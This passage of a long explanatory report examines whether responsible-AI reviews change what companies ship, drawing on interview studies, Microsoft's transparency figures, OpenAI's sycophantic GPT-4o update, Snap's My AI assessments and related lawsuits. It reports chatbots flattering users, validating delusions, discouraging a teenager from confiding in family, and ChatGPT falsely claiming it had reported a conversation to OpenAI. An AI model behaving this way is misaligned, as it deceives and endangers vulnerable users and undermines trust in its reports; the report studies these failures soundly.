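| Sticky stories | Time spent and harms named for real projects | 2, with a few unchecked reports of 4 |
| RiskRAG | Explanations of an imagined choice of model | 3. Proposing a mitigation |
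| Impact Assessment Card | Emails about harms already identified | None directly, but it may help people act on 2 and 3 |
| Cowgill and colleagues' field experiment | Bias in working programs | 4. Changing the product, though only in an exercise |

Cowgill and colleagues also come closest to testing the fifth step, whether users fare better, because they measured errors in predictions about real people. But no employer used the programs, so nobody gained or lost a job because of them.

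A large company could run the missing experiment on its own launches. It could randomly choose which teams see sticky stories during their impact assessments, then have someone who doesn't know which teams saw them compare the planned features with those that shipped. If 20% of features normally gain a new mitigation and the stories raise this to 25%, the company would need about 1,090 features in each group, or 2,180 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Microsoft's nearly 2,500 reviews a year would be enough, although the number needed would be higher because features from the same team tend to resemble each other.

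## What happens to review findings inside companies

Experiments can show that a tool helps developers name more harms, but not what a company does with their list of harms afterwards. Researchers have to observe the work or interview the people who do it to find out. Companies also publish figures about their own reviews, but these mostly show how many reviews took place.

### Watching the forms go unused

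Before designing their sticky stories, Nahar and colleagues spent parts of 2023 with a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to do responsible-AI work. They sat in on three governance team meetings, eight project meetings, and four sessions in which a member of the governance team worked with a data scientist. They also interviewed two governance staff and three data scientists. They observed for about 22 hours in total.

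The governance team had written templates, broken the tasks into steps, coached people individually and checked on their progress. But one data scientist using a system design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and concentrated on tracing data sources, which she needed to do anyway. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if they were compulsory. Another team completed them only afterwards, to show clients that it had complied.

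Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in project meetings to which the organisation had invited the governance team. When the researchers asked a data scientist directly about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

An assessment written after the work is finished can't have changed the work. It may look much like one written at the start, though, so a company that counts completed assessments will probably count both.

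The researchers studied only one organisation, could not record its meetings, and would have missed an engineer raising a worry over lunch. Some of its projects may have been low-risk, but someone who answers instantly hasn't checked for risks. At this organisation, the process mostly failed before anyone had a finding to act on. At companies that employ people to look for harm, the problem is instead that somebody else decides what to do about their findings.

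### More control over measuring than fixing

Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who did responsible-AI work at eight technology companies (*Minimum Viable Ethics*, 2024). The companies had between 300 and 300,000 employees. Half the interviewees worked for social media companies, and five were contractors or volunteers.

The staff in the study had made real progress in establishing reviews, tools and documentation. It was less clear whether any of this changed products, and many admitted that they didn't know much about how product teams reached their decisions.

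One engineer's team had built a fairness measure into the company's A/B testing platform so that anyone testing a new version would see it, but the engineer said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". An applied scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures was asked to help with a major launch three months away, and summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

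Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that responsible-AI staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring something new doesn't usually conflict with anyone's goals, because the team can add a number to a dashboard and keep its launch date. A fix may take up engineers' time, remove something customers like or lower the measure of success. For the hypothetical mood feature, staff could probably get permission to ask some users how often they see friends, but to cap messages they would need the product manager to accept losing some returning users.

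Even measuring a product's behavior can require help that the product team has no reason to give. One team didn't give reviewers access to a version that matched what users would get, so the reviewers had to write their own software to collect the product's outputs. Another interviewee tried to track launch dates, but product teams sometimes kept them secret.

Many of the staff nevertheless thought that product managers should make the final decision. The applied scientist was frustrated by compromises made for speed, but accepted that a product also has to be useful and affordable. This view has some merit, because a reviewer with a veto would get the blame for a harmful launch but not for blocking a helpful feature, and so might refuse too much. But a product manager's incentives usually favor launching.

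### A compromise, and problems that staff already knew about

The same applied scientist described a dispute over a generative-AI product. The responsible-AI team had evaluated possible harms and wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused to reduce that functionality at all because it was an exciting feature to sell. After some argument, the product team kept it but adopted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

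The review changed the product, but not where the two teams disagreed most. The paper doesn't identify the functionality or report whether anyone later misused it, so it's hard to judge how bad the compromise was. A company could truthfully record this launch as changed after review, and someone reading that record wouldn't know that the product team had rejected a major recommendation.

Product teams also liked quick fixes. Before public demonstrations of some important products, one company introduced a blocklist across all its systems, which broke some of them. The applied scientist guessed that product teams would choose such "band-aid solutions" nine times out of ten when responsible-AI staff weren't involved. Blocking words can also cause harm, because a filter that removes outputs mentioning certain identities may prevent some insults but also makes people with those identities disappear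 from the product.

Ahlawat and colleagues report that several interviewees at different companies said staff had known before release about some of the problems that later dominated news about generative-AI products, but that the companies hadn't made fixing them a priority. (The paper attributes this to "several" participants but lists only two.) If the interviewees are right, a failure to anticipate harm can't explain those cases.

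Warnings that came true don't prove that companies set their priorities badly, since those are the warnings people remember. If a team lists 100 risks before a launch and three end up in the news, staff can correctly say they knew about all three, but they also knew about 97 others that caused no scandal. Judging the decision fairly would require the whole list from before the launch, with the reasons for the ranking. A company's own records might include this, but interviews can't supply it.

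### Regulation, quality and crisis

Since responsible-AI staff could seldom order a change, they had to persuade people. Three arguments worked.

The most effective argument for acting on review findings was that the law required it. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Some companies had created whole teams to document models or make ad delivery fairer because existing or expected laws covered those subjects.

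The second argument was that responsible AI makes a better product. Some staff used this argument to avoid debates about values, while others believed it. Customers do dislike chatbots that invent facts or insult them. Staff at social media companies looked for ways to treat users more fairly that would also keep them on the platform or increase their use of it.

The third was a crisis, such as an election, public unrest or a burst of bad publicity, when companies gave responsible-AI staff unusual freedom. One staff member said they could then be "more heavy-handed in how we fix the model". Such changes can last. An engineer who had built a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during high-risk periods turned it into a broader project.

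The ethics work that survives fits what the business already wants. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of something that a company can usefully release. A product manager on a responsible-AI team said that if there was no near-term legal risk, and making the product fairer would clearly make it perform worse, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

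Each argument also has its own weaknesses. When one team moved towards legal compliance, a member who had worked on transparency felt they were now doing right by the company but "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products". The quality argument favours large groups of users. For example, an engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance because this "little sliver of content" wouldn't affect the product team's main goals. The crisis argument can usually be made only after people have been hurt.

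Staff worried about users becoming dependent on the mood feature would get little help from any of the three. They could cite New York's new law to argue for protecting users under 18, but not for protecting a lonely adult. The quality argument would work against them because heavy use by lonely people looks like success, so they would have to wait for a scandal.

More regulation could fill part of this gap, and many interviewees hoped it would. But Ahlawat and colleagues, drawing on research into privacy and employment law, warn that companies get to decide what a vague requirement means, and that courts and regulators may later treat the companies' own procedures as proof of compliance. A law that required only an assessment of "wellbeing risks" could therefore produce thousands of assessments but very few safeguards such as message caps.

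### Two kinds of decoupling

An earlier study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), describes some of the same difficulties. Four of its 25 interviews were with people who worked on machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, and most of the others were with current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies.

Ali and colleagues distinguish two kinds of decoupling: employees may not follow a company's policy in their daily work, or they may follow it while it does little to achieve its intended outcome. The organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed had mostly the first problem, and many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed described the second. The remedies differ, because a company can deal with unused templates by making them compulsory, but the completed templates may still have no effect if nobody has to act on the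 answers.

The study attributes the problem to three features of technology companies. One is the importance of launches. Product teams were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, but had no time because senior managers had promised a release date. Responsible-AI staff had better experiences when teams consulted them at the idea stage, but teams more often came to them at the end, when a major suggestion meant rushed work or a delay.

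Metrics also play a role. An intern whom the researchers call James worked at a company whose business depended on engagement, meaning how much people use a product. The default was to leave the product alone, and to change that, his team had to show that doing so would lose the company more money than slowing some activity down. He didn't think he saw any evidence that strong while he was there.

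The same thing could easily happen with the mood feature. Nobody would have to prove that a second weekly message was harmless before sending it, but anyone who wanted to stop it would have to prove that it did damage, and a short A/B test couldn't show that. One interviewee was told that getting the chief executive to make a measure of ethics or fairness a main company goal would have "changed everything". That may be right, but staff also found such measures hard to define. Engineers given a fairness toolkit asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer.

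The last problem is constant reorganisation. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. Responsible-AI staff with little formal authority depend on knowing whom to ask and who owes them a favour, and a reorganisation can make that knowledge useless. The manager who promised a fix may also no longer be in charge of the product when the fix is due.

Some products may have escaped scrutiny. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a team at their company that worked on it. A director at another large company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical issues "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. But academics had publicly criticised the algorithms in his part of the company for racial bias several times.

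People who did raise concerns felt exposed. One man left a company where he had started the responsible-AI work, because he expected to be the person who would have to tell a team to cancel a launch, and nothing protected him if he did. Interviewees thought that colleagues from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this pressure. A finding that never gets written down because the person who noticed it was worried about their job won't show up in any review. (Microsoft reports that it has since updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, among other changes.)

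### How far the interviews can be trusted

The two interview studies agree closely, but they are not entirely independent. Ahlawat and colleagues built on Ali and colleagues' ideas, both teams recruited through LinkedIn and referrals, and some people may have taken part in both studies. Both teams also mainly interviewed people whose advice product teams could reject. Product managers might remember more occasions when they took the advice, or have good reasons for the times they didn't.

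Refusals to take part could also have biased the results. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Employees of the most secretive companies are probably missing, and their experiences could have been better or worse than those reported.

These interviews are therefore good evidence of how findings get stuck, but poor evidence of how often this happens. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure is a share of auditors, not of recommendations, so it would include an auditor who had seen 99 recommendations adopted and one ignored.

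The evidence is also getting old, since these researchers did their fieldwork in 2022 and 2023, when many companies were still working out their procedures for generative AI. Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) again found, in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, that developers weren't putting ethical guidelines properly into practice. But they interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51, recruited mostly through their own contacts and online forums, so this is only a weak sign that the problem has persisted.

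### The case for required reviews

Some interviewees gave a more hopeful account. At companies with well-established procedures, a product had to pass several checkpoints, and named people had to approve it. These reviews were often optional at first, and one person remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. The companies later made the reviews compulsory, with support from senior managers.

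Once product teams knew a review was coming, they had to think about possible harms in advance. Senior managers also seemed to read the documents closely. They asked how teams had chosen their tests and pointed out results that looked cherry-picked. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked under a similar system, with a compulsory assessment and a committee that had to approve sensitive uses. They mostly liked it, and one said it would "catch things that might have otherwise gone through the net".

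If required reviews do make teams think ahead, much of their benefit won't appear in their findings. Suppose the mood feature's product manager wants the chatbot to message people at two in the morning, when they are most likely to reply. She knows a reviewer will object, so she drops the idea before writing the assessment. The reviewer then finds nothing wrong with the timing. Someone who judged the review by its findings would conclude that it had achieved nothing, although it had prevented the late-night messages.

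Researchers could look for this effect by comparing features from before and after a company made its reviews compulsory. The comparison would be stronger if the company introduced the requirement in some divisions a year earlier than in others, because industry changes would then affect both groups. So far, the evidence is mainly the impressions of people who work on the reviews.

Making reviews compulsory would probably have helped at the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed, where a developer said she would not use the templates unless she had to. But the requirement would have to apply before the team started building. People can also meet a requirement without letting it affect their work, as the team that filled in its templates for clients shows.

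#### Fixing things in stages

A company can also require a review and still launch a product before it is perfect. Some companies insisted on essential changes before launch and gave lower priority to those that would take longer. Staff and product teams agreed on a timetable that spread the mitigations over several releases.

Letting teams fix some problems after launch seems sensible, because a team that had to fix every problem it recorded before launching would soon record fewer. For the mood feature, the team might have to make sure before the first release that it doesn't send cheerful messages to bereaved users, since one could hurt someone on the first day. A regular survey about friendships could wait a few weeks, because nobody will have lost touch with their friends by then.

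Fixes postponed until after launch may never be made. The product team needs something from the reviewers before a launch, but may not afterwards. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics work outside a product team's formal goals was likely to lose priority repeatedly. The people who would follow up may also lose their jobs, as several of the study's interviewees did in layoffs before or after their interviews. A promise to fix something in the second release is much more reliable if that release can't go ahead without the fix.

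#### Learning from use

Some responsible-AI staff defended what they called "release and review". They argued that nobody can anticipate every way people will use a new product, and that too much caution means never finding out. One thought their company was right to present a new product to customers as highly experimental, because this left "room for it to mess up" and made it easier to release.

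Releasing a product as an experiment is reasonable when nobody can detect its harms in advance, which may well be true of dependence, as long as someone keeps looking for problems after the launch and has the power to fix them. It is much harder to justify when staff have already found a serious problem. Users who see the word "experimental" learn that something may go wrong, but not what, and a lonely user is unlikely to read it as a warning about her friendships.

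#### Building the fix into shared tools

Responsible-AI staff could avoid some of these negotiations by building a mitigation once, such as a filter for harmful content, and offering it for use in any of the company's products. Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff usually developed such tools with one product team, showed that they worked, and then added them to the company's shared software.

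Staff have less persuading to do with a shared tool than with a separate recommendation to each team, and the tool stays in use when a particular manager leaves. But shared tools suit some harms better than others. A filter for hateful messages can work much the same way in many products, while the right number of follow-up messages depends on what the messages are for, so staff still had to do a lot of work on individual products.

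### What Microsoft counts

Company statistics could show how often reviews lead to changes. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report has some of the most detailed figures, but they describe activity more than outcomes. It reports nearly 2,500 cases in the year to June 2026, about ten every working day. Its chapter on how the company develops and releases AI doesn't give the number of launches that reviewers changed, delayed or refused.

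It isn't entirely clear what the 2,500 are, because Microsoft describes them in different places as reviews of products and features, releases it assessed, and cases employees submitted for guidance. A submission doesn't have to lead to a release, so these could be three different numbers. An older Microsoft training page, *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, describes an employee who submitted three uses of a technology for review, and it's unclear whether that would count as one case or three.

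Nearly 30% of the more than 450 Sensitive Use cases were solutions that Microsoft built for particular customers, so many of them never became public features. The team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, and almost a quarter of them arrived in the latest year. Demand for reviews is growing, but that could mean either wider scrutiny or less time for each case.

Coverage figures can mislead in another way. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that its oversight covered every flagship model added to the company's Azure OpenAI Service. A model that reviewers had rejected would never have been added, so this figure can't show whether they rejected any.

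Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported Microsoft's claim that it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. The company's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international scheme for companies to describe their AI governance, distinguishes restricted uses from sensitive ones. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, its current Standard forbids uses in the restricted categories. For one of its own customer-service agents, teams run automated safety tests and halt deployment if the results aren't good enough. These accounts don't include how often Microsoft turns down an application or halts a deployment.

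The report's case studies come closer to showing an effect. For example, Microsoft released Copilot Health only to adults in the United States because its user research before the launch had covered that group. The team seems to have limited the launch to fit its evidence, as one would hope. But Microsoft chose which cases to publish, and readers can't tell whether the team would have made the same decision without a review.

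Microsoft publishes a breakdown of results for problems that people report after a release. Its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The company classed 28% of these cases as "not a vulnerability", 21.3% as disclosure of information and 13%, or about 80 cases, as harm derived from AI. The breakdown doesn't show how many problems the company fixed. The centre also takes reports of apparent faults, so a user who has gradually become dependent on a chatbot probably wouldn't think of writing to it.

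All of these figures come from the company that the reviews are meant to restrain. They are probably accurate, though it isn't clear exactly what they count, and no outside researcher could have collected them. The interviews are more independent, but they depend on the memories of people who often didn't see the final decision. Neither source can replace a record of what reviewers recommended and what the company then released.

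Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a statistic that would show much more directly whether findings change what ships. A company that has built a measure of harm into its A/B testing platform could count how often an update crosses the agreed limit and gets approved anyway. If 40 updates a year crossed a limit on users' isolation and 36 launched unchanged, the measure would clearly have little influence. Publishing this count would give product teams a reason to argue for a looser limit, so the company would need to publish the limit as well.

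## Features that shipped, changed or were withdrawn

For a few features, outsiders can compare what a company knew before launch with what it released, because the company publicly explained its mistake, a regulator obtained its documents, or employees talked to reporters. The most complete record is of an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled anger.

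The problem came partly from how OpenAI trains its models. A model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, because users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

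*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company's engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and A/B tested a handful of them with some users. Four employees said one version, known internally as HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the rate of return had become an important measure at the company, though some staff had objected when the product team began tracking usage in 2023.

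The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought something was wrong with it. It went too far to keep conversations going, and it validated users in exaggerated language.

The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company launched even though testers had named the harm, and not just felt the vague unease that OpenAI's account implies.

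Failure to foresee the harm explains little of this in either case. OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But none of the company's launch checks tested for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

OpenAI therefore chose the good numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it has since called "the wrong call". Whether it was unreasonable at the time depends partly on how the testers had reacted to earlier updates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the testers had felt uneasy about all of them and most had turned out fine, their doubts about this one would have meant little, but if they had rarely objected before, the company should have paid much more attention. OpenAI hasn't published those earlier reactions.

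#### Release and rollback

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them absurdly. When one jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

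A weekend of public use revealed a problem that the A/B test had missed, possibly because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and many people like praise. Those who find the praise alarming are more likely to post a screenshot of it than to use the feedback button.

The rollback also didn't fully fix the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore continued to use a version that was still too sycophantic, though less so.

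In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would do less about dependence, since dependent users may be satisfied.

### What happened to the new launch rules

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would block a launch based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates and their known limitations.

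GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that it was better at detecting mental health problems but couldn't recognize harmful patterns over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory found that it responded much better in simulated crises but still poorly when users felt addicted to chatbots.

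Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for the British newspaper The Observer, describes a later comparison by Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York. Nicholls tested how five models responded to a simulated user who became steadily more delusional. GPT-4o consistently validated the delusions, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 was consistently safe and became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing.

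This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI changed its product, but weaker evidence that the launch rules caused the change, because the company was also responding to news reports, alarming emails from users and, from August, a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

Some users found GPT-5, the safer model, cold and felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and some users held a funeral for it.

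The episode fits the prediction that developers resist mitigations that lower their measure of success. It is also a case of Collingridge's dilemma, because some people had come to rely on GPT-4o by the time OpenAI tried to retire it.

None of these accounts describes a launch that OpenAI blocked under its new rule. OpenAI may still have used the rule, because a version that testers rejected would probably never have had a public name.

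### Research findings that waited

OpenAI's researchers had evidence about heavy use before the April update. In autumn 2024 they worked with an MIT team to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and follow 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. They began the project because of a new, more humanlike voice feature. Outside testers who tried it early had told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

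The voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because people who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more.

The researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed, but OpenAI added break reminders months later, after reports that some users had been severely affected.

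A break reminder is easy to build and remove, so it needed less evidence than a permanent change would have, even if the colleagues' criticism of the study was fair. OpenAI could also have tested the reminder to find out whether the researchers were right.

In 2020 Replika, an AI companion app, was using OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some employees thought it was too risky to let Replika use the model, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Internal concern may have caused both changes, but the published account doesn't establish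 that.

#### Adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, reversing the policy it had adopted after the debate about Replika. When it announced the change, it still planned to ask a new council of eight outside experts on wellbeing how this might affect users.

A member of the council told The Observer in February 2026 that the council had opposed the feature, and a second source close to the council confirmed this. OpenAI decided to go ahead anyway. The member called the experience "sobering" but accepted that the council could only advise.

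In March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The council's advice may have contributed, but it wasn't enough by itself. Employees had also argued that the plan contradicted the company's mission, and investors worried that it would invite regulation and put off business customers. At the time, OpenAI was cutting back its consumer projects as it prepared to sell shares. The company said it had higher priorities and still believed in treating adults like adults.

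#### Searchable conversations

OpenAI withdrew another feature very soon after launching it in 2025. The feature let users make the ChatGPT conversations they shared discoverable through search engines. Users had to select the option in a pop-up window, and OpenAI at first called its label "sufficiently clear", but some may have thought they were only creating a link for a friend. After Fast Company raised the problem, OpenAI removed the option because it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident, according to Fortune (2025).

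Accidental disclosure is a familiar harm that a privacy review could reasonably have caught. OpenAI withdrew the option quickly, but then had to work with search engines to remove conversations they had already indexed.

### Snap's My AI

My AI is a chatbot inside Snapchat, a messaging app with many teenage users. Snapchat's owner, Snap, is a downstream developer because it built My AI on OpenAI's technology. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), obtained five successive versions of Snap's data protection impact assessment for the chatbot. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) compares them in unusual detail.

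| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Snap starts considering a generative-AI feature |
| February 24 | Snap dates its first assessment |
| February 27 | Snap releases My AI to paying subscribers |
| April 13 | Snap dates its second assessment |
| April 19 | Snap releases My AI to all UK users |
| May 19 and 26 | Snap dates its third and fourth assessments |
| October 6 | The ICO issues a preliminary enforcement notice |
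| November 22 | Snap provides its fifth assessment |

Snap finished the first assessment three days before launch, which left little time to change the design. (It had also reviewed privacy and other risks in separate internal documents, which may have had more influence.)

In the first four versions, Snap rated harm to users aged 13 to 17 as probable and significant. It recorded the risk remaining after mitigations as "high" and marked it "accepted". UK law requires a company to consult the ICO before going ahead when the remaining risk is high, and Snap hadn't done so. Snap said the entry was a mistake. A senior executive said that the risk had been judged medium at a series of meetings in February, and that staff had copied the error from version to version without noticing.

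The ICO accepted this explanation but pointed out that an important error had remained through four rounds of a process Snap called rigorous. If the explanation is right, for three months nobody at Snap corrected arguably the most important line in the document, even before releasing the chatbot to everyone. An assessment that people read so carelessly is unlikely to have affected many decisions.

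The staged release may have made matters worse for teenagers. They made up about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily UK users in 2024, but about 35.5% of My AI's daily users while only subscribers had access. Snap sometimes tries new features on subscribers first because they are its most engaged users. The assessment identified teenagers as the group most at risk, but neither of its first two versions listed any measures specifically for them.

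Snap's early assessments relied on a notice that told users not to share sensitive information with My AI. Snap later removed that instruction from the notice without recording a reason, despite evidence that users were sharing such information.

#### What the regulator changed

In October 2023 the ICO (2023) announced its provisional view that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of My AI, particularly to children. It threatened to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until Snap produced a proper assessment. About six weeks later Snap completed the fifth version of its assessment, which was much better. Snap now explained its ratings instead of giving them in single words, and described alternative measures it had considered and rejected.

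One of the seven main risks in Snap's assessment was that teenagers might share too much with My AI or rely on it too heavily for emotional support, "potentially leading to isolation or loneliness". An assessment made under data protection law can therefore cover harms such as emotional dependence, although Snap's did so almost nine months after launch.

Snap also revised its privacy policy, its parental tools and the notice users see when they first open My AI, and listed measures specifically for teenagers. The ICO closed the case in May 2024 without an enforcement order. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told other companies to deal with such risks before bringing products to market.

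The decision is good evidence that a regulator can improve an assessment, but it can't show that teenagers fared better, because the ICO examined whether Snap had considered the risks and did not endorse the company's conclusions. For example, the ICO did not judge whether it was reasonable for Snap to think people would, if anything, be more cautious about what they told My AI than about what they typed into older services.

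### When the rules permit the harm

In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal rulebook for Meta's chatbots had allowed them to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

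Neither human testers nor an automated reviewer could have corrected these rules. A red-teamer who got a chatbot to flirt with a simulated 13-year-old would have recorded the response as acceptable because the rules allowed it.

Another set of leaked documents concerned chatbots that contact users first. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that Meta was training chatbots to do this to "improve re-engagement and user retention". This is close to the hypothetical mood feature, but the aim in the leaked documents was to bring people back, not to comfort them.

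### What the lawsuits allege

Lawsuits may eventually reveal more about what companies knew, because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. So far the lawsuits consist mostly of allegations.

The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported that several states investigating the safety of OpenAI's users subpoenaed the company in June 2026. Florida sued OpenAI that month, and eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Oregon sued in November, accusing the company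 of endangering children and misleading parents.

Claims that a company misled people depend on the difference between what it told the public and what it knew. If these cases go to trial, the states will want to see launch reviews, test results and staff messages, which are the records researchers lack.

Families have brought cases over the deaths of relatives. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested he call a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. OpenAI has expressed sympathy for the family and says the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context.

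After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This acknowledgement is more useful than most of the allegations because the company itself confirmed a specific weakness. OpenAI has argued in court filings that users who suffered harm had breached its terms of service. Those terms do little to protect a teenager in crisis who hasn't read them, though the argument may be a sound legal defence.

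Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, faced claims that its products had contributed to several teenagers' suicides and encouraged violence against relatives. It settled lawsuits brought by several families and says it invested "tremendous effort and resources in safety". A settlement does not establish whether the design caused the harm, and internal documents may stay private.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In December it announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform and that the service would keep running, subject to court approval. The buyer would take over the platform's features, but the people who designed them may no longer be there to explain them.

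### Looking for harm after launch

Companies can find harms after launch that they missed before it, if someone looks for them. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them.

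OpenAI later began to measure distress among its users. After releasing GPT-5, it analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that this came to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on OpenAI's 800 million weekly users. Another 1.2 million had conversations that indicated plans to harm themselves.

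These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many users would have been unwell anyway, since nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year. The definitions are also unclear. A member of OpenAI's wellbeing council told The Observer that even the council didn't know how the company arrived at the figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI says the estimates are uncertain and may change significantly.

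Still, signs this common are easy to compare in an A/B test. By the formula used earlier for rare harms, a test with about 34,000 users in each arm would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14%. OpenAI could easily have run a test that large in April 2025, but it wasn't yet counting these signs.

#### People who read the conversations

Software can flag conversations, but people must decide how to handle the serious ones. OpenAI has described a small team that reviews conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others. The team can ban accounts, and the company may refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

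Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team can't keep up with the disturbing content in the millions of messages it has to review. One former member felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living.

A user may also wrongly believe that somebody is monitoring the conversation. Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a delusion that ChatGPT encouraged, and eventually came out of it with help from a different chatbot. According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler studied the full conversation and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI.

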